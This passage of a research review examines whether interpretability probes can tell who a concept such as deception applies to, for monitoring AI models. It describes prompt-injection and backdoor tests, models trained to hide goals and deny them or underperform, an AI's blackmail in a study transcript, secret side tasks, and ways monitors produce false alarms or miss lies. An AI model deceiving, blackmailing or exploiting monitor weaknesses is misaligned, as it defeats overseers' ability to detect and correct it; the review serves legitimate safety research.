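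That conclusion applies to one readout under one set of conditions, and the timing of the question may matter a lot. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same passage after two different questions. The model correctly supplied an adjective when asked what word would come next, but "adjective" didn't appear in the readout. Adjective-related words did appear, at three positions in the passage, when it was asked what part of speech would come next. The model used the property both times, but the property's name entered the J-space only when the task required naming it.

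Dawlah and colleagues asked about roles after the sentence, so at the positions they probed, the model did not yet have to prepare an answer about who acted. Putting the question first would test whether roles enter the J-space when the model has to report them. The lens might also show "doctor" near the top of its list just before the answer, as it showed "Soccer" before the model named its sport. If so, the list would still not show the doctor's role, but the question would specify it, and an auditor could recover the binding by asking about each role in turn.

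Other methods could read the roles that the lens misses, and the probes on the full stream already do so for familiar pairs. Gurnee and colleagues note that methods that describe activations in free text can express relationships the J-lens cannot, but that they require more resources and are more likely to invent details. Dawlah and colleagues propose running one such method, natural language autoencoders, on Gemma-3-27B-IT with the same sentences.

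They also leave open whether their result holds in realistic monitoring. All their sentences describe other people, and the model learns who has which role from reading those sentences. An assistant that plans to mislead its user may never have read a sentence describing that plan. Its role would then come from its own decision, and nobody has yet tested whether the J-space represents that kind of binding any better.

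## Propositional probes: reading out who has which attribute

For the sentences that Dawlah and colleagues used, the models' activations contained information about roles that the J-lens readout did not. Recovering such information requires a readout that returns more than a list of words. Propositional probes return statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse), which link an attribute to a particular person. They build on an earlier finding about how language models track which attribute belongs to whom.

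### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt gave models short texts, such as one saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. A model can learn in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the text links Bob to Thailand, so the model has to represent that link in its activations.

They proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract tag, which they call a binding ID. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his. In their account, the tag is a vector that the model adds to the vector for the word:

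| Token | Activation |
|---|---|
| Alice | *f*(Alice) + *n*₀ |
| France | *g*(France) + *c*₀ |
| Bob | *f*(Bob) + *n*₁ |
| Thailand | *g*(Thailand) + *c*₁ |

The tags *n*₀ and *c*₀ need not be the same vector, as long as the model treats them as a match.

The researchers tested the idea on LLaMA-30B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, by copying activations from one text into another and leaving the rest unchanged. Suppose a second text begins with a sentence about Carol and Italy. The activation at "Italy" carries the tag *c*₀, so copying it over the one at "France" should make the model place Alice in Rome. The model's answers changed as predicted. When the researchers also copied the name's activation, the model gave the new country for the new person. When asked about the original person, it gave all the options roughly equal probabilities.

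The tag appears to be more than a record of each word's position. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information that attention uses, so that the two names seemed to trade places, the model's answers barely changed.

The most direct test changed the tags but not the words. The researchers estimated the difference *c*₁ − *c*₀ from 500 samples. Adding it at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" swaps the two countries' tags. They did the same for the names, and measured accuracy against the original text.

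| Tags exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Names and countries | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging one set of tags reverses the answers, and exchanging both sets restores them. Random vectors of the same length leave accuracy at 97% or higher. Together, these results are strong evidence that the model matches names with countries through a shared tag.

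Tags estimated from one task also work on others, though less well. In a test with three pairs in the text, where chance is 33%, the researchers erased the tags and put back estimated ones. Accuracy was 88% with tags estimated from the same task, 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and 47% with tags from a task about biographies. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

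The tag *c*₁ doesn't represent Bob, and in another text it could mark a country that belongs to Laura. To find out whose country Thailand is, a probe has to compare the tag on "Thailand" with the one on a name. (The multi-slot probe uses the character's place in a list instead.)

### Finding the names and attributes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used this finding to read out which person has which attribute. They worked mainly with Tulu-2-13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each of their texts names two people and gives each person's country, occupation and favourite food, for a total of six facts. The values come from fixed lists of 60 names, 16 countries, 14 occupations and 41 foods.

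The first step detects only presence. For each list, such as occupations, a linear probe has one vector per item. The vector for "nurse" is the average activation for that word minus the average across all the occupations. To identify which item a token represents, the probe picks the one whose vector has the largest dot product with the token's activation, or returns nothing if every product falls below a threshold. The researchers chose to read each word's last token at layer 20 of 40 after tracing the model's answers back through the network to see where a word's identity mattered most.

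These probes should find Greg, Laura, nurse and physicist in the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist". They should find the same four items if the two jobs are swapped.

### The binding subspace

The second step needs a way to tell whether two tokens carry matching tags. Feng and Steinhardt had estimated differences between tags, but not how a name's tag relates to an attribute's. Feng and colleagues looked for a matrix *H* for which *n*ⱼᵀ*Hc*ₖ is high only when the name and the attribute belong together (*j* = *k*).

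One could estimate such a matrix from labelled pairs, but it would capture only the variation in those examples. The researchers derived it from the model's own behaviour instead:

1. They take a text with two people and two countries and move both names' tags to their midpoint, and likewise both countries' tags. The model can no longer tell who lives where, so it guesses.
2. They shift the two names' activations apart by adding a vector *x* to one and subtracting it from the other. They shift the countries' activations apart in the same way by a vector *y*.
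3. They measure *F*(*x*, *y*), the average probability of the correct answer when they ask about each person. Without any shift, *F* is 0.5.
4. They calculate how the effect of *x* on *F* changes with *y*, which is the mixed second derivative of *F*. This gives *H*.

A one-dimensional example shows why the method uses this derivative. Suppose *F* = 0.5 + 0.1*xy*. Separating only the names (*x* = 1, *y* = 0) leaves *F* at 0.5, because the countries still have identical tags and match both names equally well. Separating both in matching directions (*x* = 1, *y* = 1) raises *F* to 0.6, and separating them in opposite directions (*x* = 1, *y* = −1) lowers it to 0.4, because each name now matches the wrong country. The mixed derivative is 0.1, which is the strength of the link between *x* and *y*.

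In the real model, *x* and *y* have 5,120 entries each, so *H* is a 5,120 by 5,120 table of derivatives. A standard decomposition ranks its directions by strength, and the top 50 form the binding subspace.

To test this subspace, Feng and colleagues took texts with three people and swapped only the part of the activations inside it. The model then attributed one person's country to the other. The swap also worked for the third person, although they had computed *H* from texts with only two people. When they instead learned a subspace by gradient descent from two-person examples, they could not use it to swap the second and third person.

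### Scoring pairs and assembling propositions

The score for two tokens with activations *Z*ₛ and *Z*ₜ is

*d*(*s*, *t*) = *Z*ₛᵀ *U* *S*² *U*ᵀ *Z*ₜ

where *U* holds the 50 directions and *S* their strengths. In words, the probe finds each activation's coordinates along the 50 directions, multiplies them by the strengths and takes the dot product of the results. It reads both activations at layer 15, because earlier work on the circuit suggested that a name's tag and its attribute's tag are still alike there.

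As an invented example, suppose there are only two directions, with strengths 2 and 1, and the tokens have coordinates Greg (1, 1), Laura (−1, 1), nurse (1, 2) and physicist (−1, 0). The score for Greg and nurse is 2² × 1 × 1 + 1² × 1 × 2 = 6. The other scores follow the same way.

| | Greg | Laura |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | 6 | −2 |
| physicist | −4 | 4 |

Each attribute goes to the name with the highest score in its row, so "nurse" goes to Greg and "physicist" to Laura. The list that contains the attribute determines the relation. Both words are in the list of occupations, so the output is WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). If the text swapped the two jobs, the tags should change, and so should the scores.

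### Stories and Spanish translations

The researchers built the probes from texts that follow a fixed template. For testing, they had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, rewrite such texts as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish, though they also used some stories and translations to choose the detection thresholds. For comparison, they asked the probed model about each person's country, job and food, allowing only answers from the lists.

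They report two measures. Exact match is the share of texts for which the output contains all six true propositions and no others. The Jaccard index divides the number of correct propositions in the output by the number of distinct propositions in the output and the true set combined. An output with five correct propositions and one wrong one scores 5/7, or about 0.71. The table includes two of the adversarial settings discussed below.

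| Text | Jaccard, probes | Jaccard, model's answers | Exact match, probes | Exact match, model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Story | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Spanish story | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Template, prompt injection | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Story, prompt injection | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Spanish story, prompt injection | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
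| Spanish story, backdoor | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

When Feng and colleagues replaced the binding subspace with a random one, the Jaccard index on template texts fell from 0.99 to 0.33 and exact match fell to zero. A probe that found every attribute but gave them all to one person would get three of the six propositions right and also score 0.33 (3/9). A probe without binding therefore scores roughly 0.33 on these texts, and the binding score adds the rest.

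On the harder texts, many errors occur before binding. The probe for foods identified the right set of foods in 85% of the stories but only 58% of the Spanish ones. If detection errors on the four lists were independent, they alone would limit exact match to about 68% on stories and 35% in Spanish. The actual figures are 55% and 26%, so better detection of individual words would probably help more than better binding.

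### When the model's answers depart from the text

For the prompt injection, the researchers put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before each text. The model's answers became much less accurate, but the probes' output hardly changed. For the backdoor, they trained the model to answer wrongly when the text was in Spanish, a change that an English-speaking developer might not notice. The model then got nothing right, but the probes' propositions still had a Jaccard index of 0.68.

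The model evidently still represented the text mostly accurately while giving false answers about it. The injection is a mild test of the probes, though, because an order to answer the opposite doesn't require the model to represent Greg as anything but a nurse. The backdoor training did disturb the readout, reducing exact match from 26% to 9%. Both attacks targeted the model's answers, and neither was designed to mislead the probes.

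The third setting was gender bias. In 400 texts, the researchers stated two people's occupations and countries, then gave the gender of the person in each country. To work out a CEO's gender, for example, the model has to connect the occupation with the country and the country with the gender. A biased model does better when the text fits the stereotype, such as when the CEO is male. Both the model's answers and the binding scores showed this bias, but it was significantly smaller in the scores.

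Feng and colleagues conclude that bias affects the model both when it binds gender to occupation and when it answers the question. A probe can avoid the bias in the answer but not the bias in the binding, because it reads the link the model has made. If a model wrongly binds a threat to a character who fits the stereotype of a criminal, an accurate propositional probe would return the same mistake.

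### Unusual word order and a third person

Adding long descriptions between a name and its country did not affect the probes, but changing the word order did. In one set of texts, a sentence names Alice and Bob, the next gives the country of "the latter", and the last gives the country of "the former", so the countries appear in the reverse order of the names. Exact match was 44% on these texts, compared with 25% for assigning each country at random and 0% for matching strictly by order. The tags seem to reflect both the meaning of the sentences and the order of the words.

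In 78% of the failures, the probe assigned both countries to the same person. Requiring each person to have exactly one country raised exact match to 76%. This correction depends on knowing how the attributes should be distributed. That distribution is unknown when monitoring a conversation for deception, since all or none of the participants might be deceptive.

The scores also did not clearly separate the second person from the third, even though swapping their parts of the subspace changed the model's answers. Some of the 50 directions may be unrelated to binding and add noise to the scores. Feng and colleagues think the method may be too noisy for more than two people. The blackmail test from the emotion study involves at least four people (Alex, Kyle, Jessica and the chief executive).

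### Three signals for one link

Later research suggests that noise is only part of the problem. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that they retrieve a linked word by combining three signals. To separate the signals, they built pairs of texts like these:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
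- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They copied the activation at the end of the question about Ann into the model's run on the question about Tim, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer. Each signal leads to a different answer from the list in Tim's text.

| Signal | Information copied from the question about Ann | Resulting answer |
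|---|---|---|
| Positional | The answer is in the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The answer goes with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The answer is "pie" itself, which the model still has to find in the text | pie |

In lists of 20 groups, the positional signal determined the answer almost by itself for groups at the beginning and end. For groups in the middle, it explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive signals mattered more for these middle groups.

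A formula combining all three signals predicted the model's probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. A purely positional account scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. That comparison is harsh because this version puts all the probability on one group. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues let the positional signal spread over nearby groups, position alone scored 0.69 to 0.84, so it still accounts for much of the pattern.

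Feng and colleagues' probe assumes one binding subspace, which they derived from texts with two people, where everyone is either first or last and the positional signal is most reliable. The subspace may therefore have captured mainly that signal. In a long transcript, the probe could then attribute a concept to an entity mentioned near the one it belongs to. This is an inference, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues intervened mostly at the end of the question, while propositional probes compare tokens within the text.

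A monitor might also find the bearer using the lexical signal, which relies on information about a name that attention has already copied onto a later word. But in "the user was deceived by the model", the activation at "deceived" cannot contain information from "model", which comes later, so a probe would have to look for the link at "model".

The positional signal weakens in long texts. When the researchers inserted 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the groups, positional information about the first half of the list almost disappeared, except for the first group. The lexical signal also weakened. Transcripts of AI agents can easily be this long, and most of their text is less neutral than the filler.

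### A grid of entities and relations

Propositional probes infer the relation from the type of word, so they always assign LivesIn to a country. This fails when two relations take the same type of word. For example, one text in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) describes Sean's two cities, then states that Jose was born in Austin and now lives in Berlin. A shared tag can link both Austin and Berlin to Jose, but it can't show which is his birthplace.

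The activation at each city encodes two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, each counted in order of appearance in the text. Berlin belongs to the second person and the second relation, so its numbers are (2, 2). A linear method recovered both numbers from two to five directions at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, and the cities formed a grid when plotted along the top two directions.

The model also uses this grid. Moving a city's activation out of its cell lowered the model's score for that city as an answer. Shifting the relation number in a question made the answer for the neighbouring relation more likely. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions reduced accuracy, while the same disturbance along random directions had little or no effect.

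A monitor would benefit from knowing the relation as well as the bearer. If the model stored "the model deceives the user about the auditor" in this way, the user and the auditor would occupy different cells in the model's row, so the code would distinguish the target of the deception from its subject matter. But the code identifies the second relation only by its order in that text, so the monitor would still have to find out whether it is "deceives" or "thanks". In a passive sentence, the row might also belong to the victim rather than the deceiver.

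The grid's position in the activations varies by topic. A probe that Dai and colleagues trained on one topic often predicted the numbers poorly on another. Its predictions improved when they added the average difference between the two topics for the same cell to the activations. Calculating this correction requires examples from the new topic with known cells. A probe trained on cities and occupations might therefore need labelled examples of deception before it could identify who deceives whom, even if the model uses the same kind of grid for both.

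On the gender-bias texts, this method identified the right person in 95% of the stereotypical cases and 94% of the others. Dai and colleagues report that both figures are higher than those for the propositional probes, but the probes were tested on older models, so the difference may not be due to the method alone. The small gap between the two kinds of text is more informative, because it suggests that the model's binding can be accurate even when it contradicts stereotypes.

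Their texts are still synthetic. On a set of real documents, they could identify the code when the passages resembled their training examples. They also do not establish how a model numbers someone whose role changes during a text, such as a person who is first the target of a plan and later makes one.

### Links that change

The propositional probe's procedure has no step for discarding an attribute that no longer applies, such as a person's former job or a plan an agent has just considered and dropped. If a text states that Greg was a nurse and is now a physicist, and both words match him well, the procedure would give him both jobs.

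*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* tested how models handle such changes, using texts that list the contents of seven boxes, give instructions to add, remove or move objects, and end with "Box 1 contains the". At the last word, probes on CodeLlama-13B, an open model from Meta, predicted whether a mentioned object was in the box the text asked about with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance is about 50%. Probes that predicted the location of any object, regardless of which box the text asked about, were less than 30% accurate, where chance is about 12%.

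The final token does not hold a complete record of all seven boxes, which is a reason to compare tokens across the text, as propositional probes do. But a probe that does this must itself apply the changes the text describes.

The model handles removal instructions crudely. When an instruction removes the hat from Box 0, the model marks the word "hat" as removed, which lowers the hat's rank as an answer for every box. This causes no visible error if there is only one hat and the instruction names the box that holds it. The researchers therefore wrote texts that would expose the mistake and counted how often the model wrongly left the object out.

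| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction removes an object from a box that never held it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and the instruction removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object and then puts it in the box in question | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark at a single layer restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations. It worked less well in the last situation, where the model also has to keep the instructions in order.

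This is a failure of binding inside the model, because the removal should apply only to the object in a particular box but applies to the object everywhere. A probe could miss this failure. On the ordinary texts, probes could read from the box number which object the instruction had removed from which box, but erasing that information did not bring the object back. Only erasing the mark on the object did. A probe that read the box number could therefore return "the hat is no longer in Box 0", which matches the text, while the model acted as if there were no hat at all.

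### From occupations to deception

Feng and colleagues decoded the three relations LivesIn, WorksAs and LikesToEat. The main experiments in the later papers concern foods, drinks, cities, jobs and objects in boxes. None of these experiments tests whether a probe can read who deceives, who intends something or who would harm whom.

Some safety concepts describe one person, as occupations do. In "Greg is a liar. Laura is a physicist", a binding score might link "liar" to Greg just as it would link "nurse" to him. Deception is harder to decode because it involves two parties in different roles. In "the model deceives the user", both the model and the user belong with "deceives". The score *d*(*s*, *t*) is symmetric and measures only whether two tokens belong together, so high scores for both would not show which is the deceiver. Feng and colleagues say future probes would have to model the binding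 of roles to their fillers, the problem that Smolensky's tensor products address.

The probes also depend on the text naming both the attribute and the person. They detect "nurse" at the token where the word appears, and they find people by name. A misleading answer seldom contains the word "deceive", and an assistant planning one may not refer to itself at all, so a probe may have no single token at which to detect deception and no name whose tag it could compare with the concept's.

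The probes also don't detect whether the text asserts a link or denies it. "Greg refused to move to Peru" links a name and a country, so the procedure could return LivesIn(Greg, Peru). With a concept such as deception, the same error would count an assistant's refusal to mislead someone as evidence that it had misled them.

The prompt-injection and backdoor tests come closest to a safety use, but in those tests the probes recovered facts stated in the text. A model's own plan to deceive may not appear there.

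## What the cases share: errors that missing bindings cause, and when they matter

A tool that reads a concept from activations needs something to connect the concept to the entity it describes. This can be the labels in the tool's training data, the place in the text where it reads, a transcript that a person checks afterwards, or an explicit comparison between a concept and an entity. The table compares the main tools on this point. It includes the probes for AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools) that Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained in *Telling FIBS* to detect statements the model believes to be false.

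| Tool | What it reads | Tokens it reads | What determines the bearer | Has anyone tested this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat deception probes | Deception | The assistant's answer, averaged | Training labels, place of reading | Only indirectly, through false alarms on fiction and role-play |
| Agent probes | Statements the model believes to be false | The last user and assistant turns, often an added question and reply | Training labels, the "you" in the question | Partly, with a denial that is a lie from one model and true from another |
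| Gemini misuse probe | Requests for cyberattacks | The user's input, highest-scoring window | Training labels | Not with the roles exchanged |
| Emotion vectors | Emotions | Any token, or an average | Speaker's turn, transcript | Yes. The vectors are relative to the speaker |
| Multi-slot probe | Character traits | Full stops in descriptions | Explicit binding, by place in a list | Yes, for characters in lists |
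| Jacobian lens | Words the model is disposed to say | Any token | Transcript | Yes. The J-space held almost no role information |
| Propositional probes | Countries, jobs and foods | Names and attribute words | Explicit binding, by matching tags | Yes, mainly for two people |

Only tools that read traits and facts stated in a text have explicit binding. The tools that developers would use to catch deception or misuse depend instead on labels and on the positions where they read activations. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents under pressure, also relies on position, aligning its probes with the relevant parts of an agent's report.

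Training labels can do more to discourage a pure presence reading than the chat probes suggest. Most of the 163,016 transcripts in FIBS, the training set that Hollinsworth and colleagues built, end with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes or no from the assistant. In some, the assistant has lied and ends by admitting it. In others, it has lied and ends with another lie by denying it. A probe that detected deception anywhere in the conversation would score both alike and get one wrong, though the assistant is the liar in both cases. The set also includes deception games, in which an honest player may be answering somebody else's lie, but the main results include no separate score for that situation.

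### Five errors

The simplest error is a false alarm that blames the assistant for someone else's deception. For example, in one audit in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an alarm on "fake" would have gone off when Claude Opus 4.5 detected that its search results were invented.

An operator who gets too many of these alarms can raise the threshold, but this also removes some true alarms, as it did with the stricter version of Google's misuse probe. The loss can be much larger if the two kinds of case have similar scores. Suppose a deception probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and average 5 when the assistant deceives and 4 when it truthfully reports someone else's deception. A threshold of 2.5 catches 99% of the assistant's deceptions but flags 93% of the truthful reports. To flag only 5% of the reports,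 the operator has to raise the threshold to about 5.65, which catches 26% of the deceptions.

Thresholds can be unreliable even without this problem. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the 2025 work on chat deception probes and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the share of deceptive responses caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%. They then tested the same method on models they had trained to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked. The median AUROC was 0.75, so the scores still partly separated lies from honest answers. But the median balanced accuracy was 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so a detector that caught 5% of the lies and flagged 1% of the honest answers would score 0.52.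 The threshold came from ordinary chat and was evidently wrong for these models.

A missing binding can lead an auditor to blame the wrong party. In the blackmail transcript that Sofroniew and colleagues describe, the "desperate" vector first rose sharply at Kyle's plea, before Alex, the AI, had taken in the deadline for its own restriction. An auditor who attributed that rise to Alex would be wrong about both who was desperate and why, since Alex would seem to have been desperate before it had a reason to be. The developer might then look for a disposition in the model that the transcript gives no evidence of.

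A reading can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose a monitor treats an active "honesty" direction as a good sign. Natarajan and colleagues describe default prompts in which honest and deceptive examples differ only in the instruction. A probe trained on these prompts may measure what someone has asked for. If a user writes "Please be completely honest with me", the direction could be active because the user asked for honesty, even while the assistant lies.

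One result from Cooney and colleagues fits this concern. Their did-you-lie probe reads the model's yes-or-no answer when the model is asked whether it lied in its last message. The probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85 when a system prompt told the model to hide what it believed about the user's gender. The median was 0.65 across the models that had learned their hidden behaviours in training and so had no such instruction in the conversation. Cooney and colleagues consider the drop consistent with an effect of the training, but a probe that had partly relied on the instruction would also lose accuracy without it.

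The last error occurs when a developer changes a direction that several bearers share. Suppressing the "desperate" vector to prevent blackmail, for example, could also make the assistant's reply to a suicidal user less urgent. A false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, but an automatic change like this alters the reply before anyone has read the conversation.

### What rare deception does to the alerts

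The number of false alarms depends on how often each kind of conversation occurs. In an example with invented figures, the assistant deceives someone in 20 of 100,000 conversations, and 2,000 others discuss somebody else's deception, such as a fraud in the news or a lying character in a novel. The detector doesn't distinguish who is being deceptive, so it flags 95% of both groups. It also flags 0.5% of the remaining conversations. A second stage, which could be a stronger model reading the transcript, keeps 90% of the flagged true cases and 5% of the other flagged conversations.

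| Conversations | Number | Alerts from the detector | Alerts after the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant deceives | 20 | 19.0 | 17.1 |
| Someone else's deception | 2,000 | 1,900.0 | 95.0 |
| Neither | 97,980 | 489.9 | 24.5 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,408.9 | 136.6 |
| Share of alerts that are right | | 0.8% | 12.5% |

In 100,000 conversations that include 20 deceptions, the detector raises about 2,409 alerts, of which 19 are correct. The second stage reduces these to about 137, which is few enough for people to read, and 17 of them are correct.

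The detector's developer might have reported a false-positive rate of 0.5%, measured on ordinary chat. Across all conversations in which the assistant is honest, the rate is 2.4% (2,389.9/99,980), almost five times as high. A test on ordinary chat can't reveal this because it leaves out the group that causes most of the alarms.

Missing bindings account for 79% of the alerts here, but fixing them would not make the detector precise. If it flagged discussions of other people's deception at the same 0.5% rate as everything else, it would still raise about 519 alerts, of which 3.7% would be correct. Deception by the assistant is so rare in this example that a small error rate on ordinary chat produces far more false alerts than there are true cases. The benefit of binding is clearer after the second stage, when about 42 alerts would remain and 41% would be correct, compared with 12.5% without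 binding.

The second stage is also less dependable than a single rate of 5% suggests. It may do worst on the cases that confused the first stage, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did on harmless security requests. If the second stage in the example kept 20% of the alerts about other people's deception instead of 5%, about 422 alerts would remain, and only 4% of them would be right.

For agents, false alarms also accumulate over the steps of a task. Hollinsworth and colleagues score each step separately and compare detectors at thresholds that flag 1% of harmless steps. If errors at different steps were independent, an honest task of 50 steps would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of setting off at least one alarm. Errors within one task are probably correlated, which would concentrate the alarms in fewer tasks. Hollinsworth and colleagues say false positives may be a challenge in realistic use. On one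 of their two sets of agent tasks, long episodes produced false positives unless they asked a more specific question, about actions towards a hidden side task.

### When a reader can supply the bearer

Some researchers would accept these numbers, because an alert is a reason to investigate, and whoever investigates has the whole transcript, including a record of which words and actions were the agent's own. If that person can tell within a minute that the liar is a character in the user's novel, the probe doesn't need to identify who is lying.

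Cooney and colleagues call a related view the weak hope for lie detectors. On this view, a detector is useful even if it responds to something merely correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour, because auditors will combine it with other evidence. They argue first that the purpose of monitoring is to prevent harm, whatever the model believes. Second, a model might have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it. Even a perfect lie detector would then detect nothing, and auditors would have to look for the goal by other means.

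The case is strongest for agents, because their actions leave a record. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to complete a side task that the user had not requested. On one set of such tasks, called SHADE-Arena, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the text of the agent's actions. On the largest Qwen model, at a 1% false-positive rate, one of their probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the start of the side task onward than a monitor running on Kimi K3, a large open model. A reviewer who opens a flagged step can see in the log what was done and who did it.

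These tests also partly control for presence. The secret instructions are in the agent's context from the beginning, but the researchers count the steps before the agent first acts on them as harmless. A probe that only detected the presence of a secret task would flag those steps too. But the harmless group also includes every step of the honest runs, so the overall AUROC doesn't show how well the probes do on the steps before the agent first acts on its secret instructions.

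An unbound reading is useful for triage only if it adds something to a search of the text, and it may not always do so. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested a much simpler method on emotional stories, representing each word by a fixed list of numbers that ignores context and averaging the lists. This reproduced the evidence that emotions can be decoded, including on new topics and in stories that never name the emotion. A story that never uses the word "desperate" can still mention rent arrears and pawn shops. The result doesn't apply to steering or to the Tylenol test, where only the dose changes, and the paper identifies these as the likelier places to find evidence about the model itself. But where an emotion reading mostly reflects vocabulary, a simple text classifier might choose the same conversations for review.

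### When the transcript does not show who intends what

The opposing view is that unbound readings fail where developers most need to monitor a model's internals. Dawlah and colleagues argue that most propositions relevant to safety are about who does what to whom.

Smith and colleagues explain why these may be the cases that matter. Developers can measure many kinds of misleading behaviour from outside. For example, they can see in an assistant's answers that it flatters users, and change its training. But if a model knows when it is being watched and deliberately behaves as an honest model would, testers have little to measure. Its transcript may show no sign of a plan, in which case a reviewer who receives an alert for "deception" cannot tell whose deception it refers to. If the conversation happens to mention a fraud, the reviewer may reasonably attribute the alert to that and close the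 case.

Cooney and colleagues' strong hope has the same requirement. They want detectors that can support claims such as "this model does not believe it has this goal" with at least 95% confidence, as part of an argument that a system is safe. They focus on this hope because a model carrying out a sophisticated plan across many conversations may need to be aware of its goal in many of them. An unbound reading can't support such a claim, since the model's representation of the goal may be active because the auditor just asked about it.

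Both views could be right about different cases. The evidence that separates them comes from pairs of cases in which the transcript is identical and only the bearer or the intention differs. Someone reading the transcript has to guess which case it is. If the concept is equally active in both cases, an unbound reading doesn't help, because it gives the same result for both. The defence of unbound readings therefore depends on such pairs being rare among the dangerous cases, or on other evidence being available, such as later actions.

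Hollinsworth and colleagues come closest to this test. They used eight models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' study. Each was trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it, so the same denial could be a lie from the model that had the goal and true from another model. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but the probe separated lies from true denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the true denials.

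The goal was a topic of both conversations, so its presence in the text can't explain the difference. This supports the claim that activations can resolve questions that the transcript doesn't. It also counts against the stronger claim that only a probe with explicit binding could do so, because this probe has no separate input for a bearer. The added question identifies the bearer by addressing the model as "you", and the training labels concern the assistant's own statements.

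The results were less consistent across models. When the researchers compared each model's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it didn't have, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for two models trained to hide a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform in mathematics. The researchers think this last model may not believe it has the goal when asked, since the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. A simpler measure, the probability of the model admitting a lie compared with denying it, did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. An auditor who could read those probabilities might not need the activations for this test.

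The eighth model also shows that a probe's reading may apply to one persona rather than to the whole model. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but to behave normally with free users. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of its false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. With free users, it flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the persona free users meet may "believe" it has no such goal. If so, the probe's reading is correct for that persona, but an auditor who tested only the free version would wrongly clear the model.

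In all these tests, the auditor already knows which goal to ask about. The tests also compare a model that has the goal with one that doesn't, so a probe could pass by detecting that someone has the goal without representing who. A stricter test would compare a case where the assistant has the goal with one where another party has it, with nothing in the text to show which. Until researchers have such results, an unbound alert is a good enough reason to open an agent's log, where the actions can show who has the goal. But if a model's transcript is clean, neither an alert nor its absence is a good basis for concluding whether the model has a hidden aim.

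## Training and testing a probe that reads who the concept applies to

A probe will learn to identify the deceiver only if its training labels depend on who the deceiver is and no easier cue predicts the labels. No published dataset appears to vary the deceiver across the assistant, the user, a third party and a fictional character, but recent studies provide enough designs and controls to work out what one should look like.

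### Four versions of one text

Each text below has four clauses, one for each possible bearer. One clause contains "deceived" and the other three contain "thanked".

| Bearer | Text |
|---|---|
| Assistant | The assistant deceived the user. The user thanked the assistant. The banker thanked the lawyer. In the novel, the captain thanked the cook. |
| User | The assistant thanked the user. The user deceived the assistant. The banker thanked the lawyer. In the novel, the captain thanked the cook. |
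| Third party | The assistant thanked the user. The user thanked the assistant. The banker deceived the lawyer. In the novel, the captain thanked the cook. |
| Fictional character | The assistant thanked the user. The user thanked the assistant. The banker thanked the lawyer. In the novel, the captain deceived the cook. |

All four versions contain the same words the same number of times, so a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, gives them identical scores. Its accuracy must be 50% when choosing between two versions and 25% when choosing among all four. Any other result means the data contains an unintended cue. The texts for the assistant and the user also form a role-swapped pair.

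Other cues need balancing:

1. **Order.** Rotate the clauses so that each bearer's clause comes first, second, third and last equally often. Otherwise, an early "deceived" would indicate the assistant.
2. **Voice.** Write half the texts entirely in the passive, as in "The user was deceived by the assistant". Mixing voices within a text would let "was" and "by" give away the answer. A probe that picks the name before the verb will then get the passive texts wrong.
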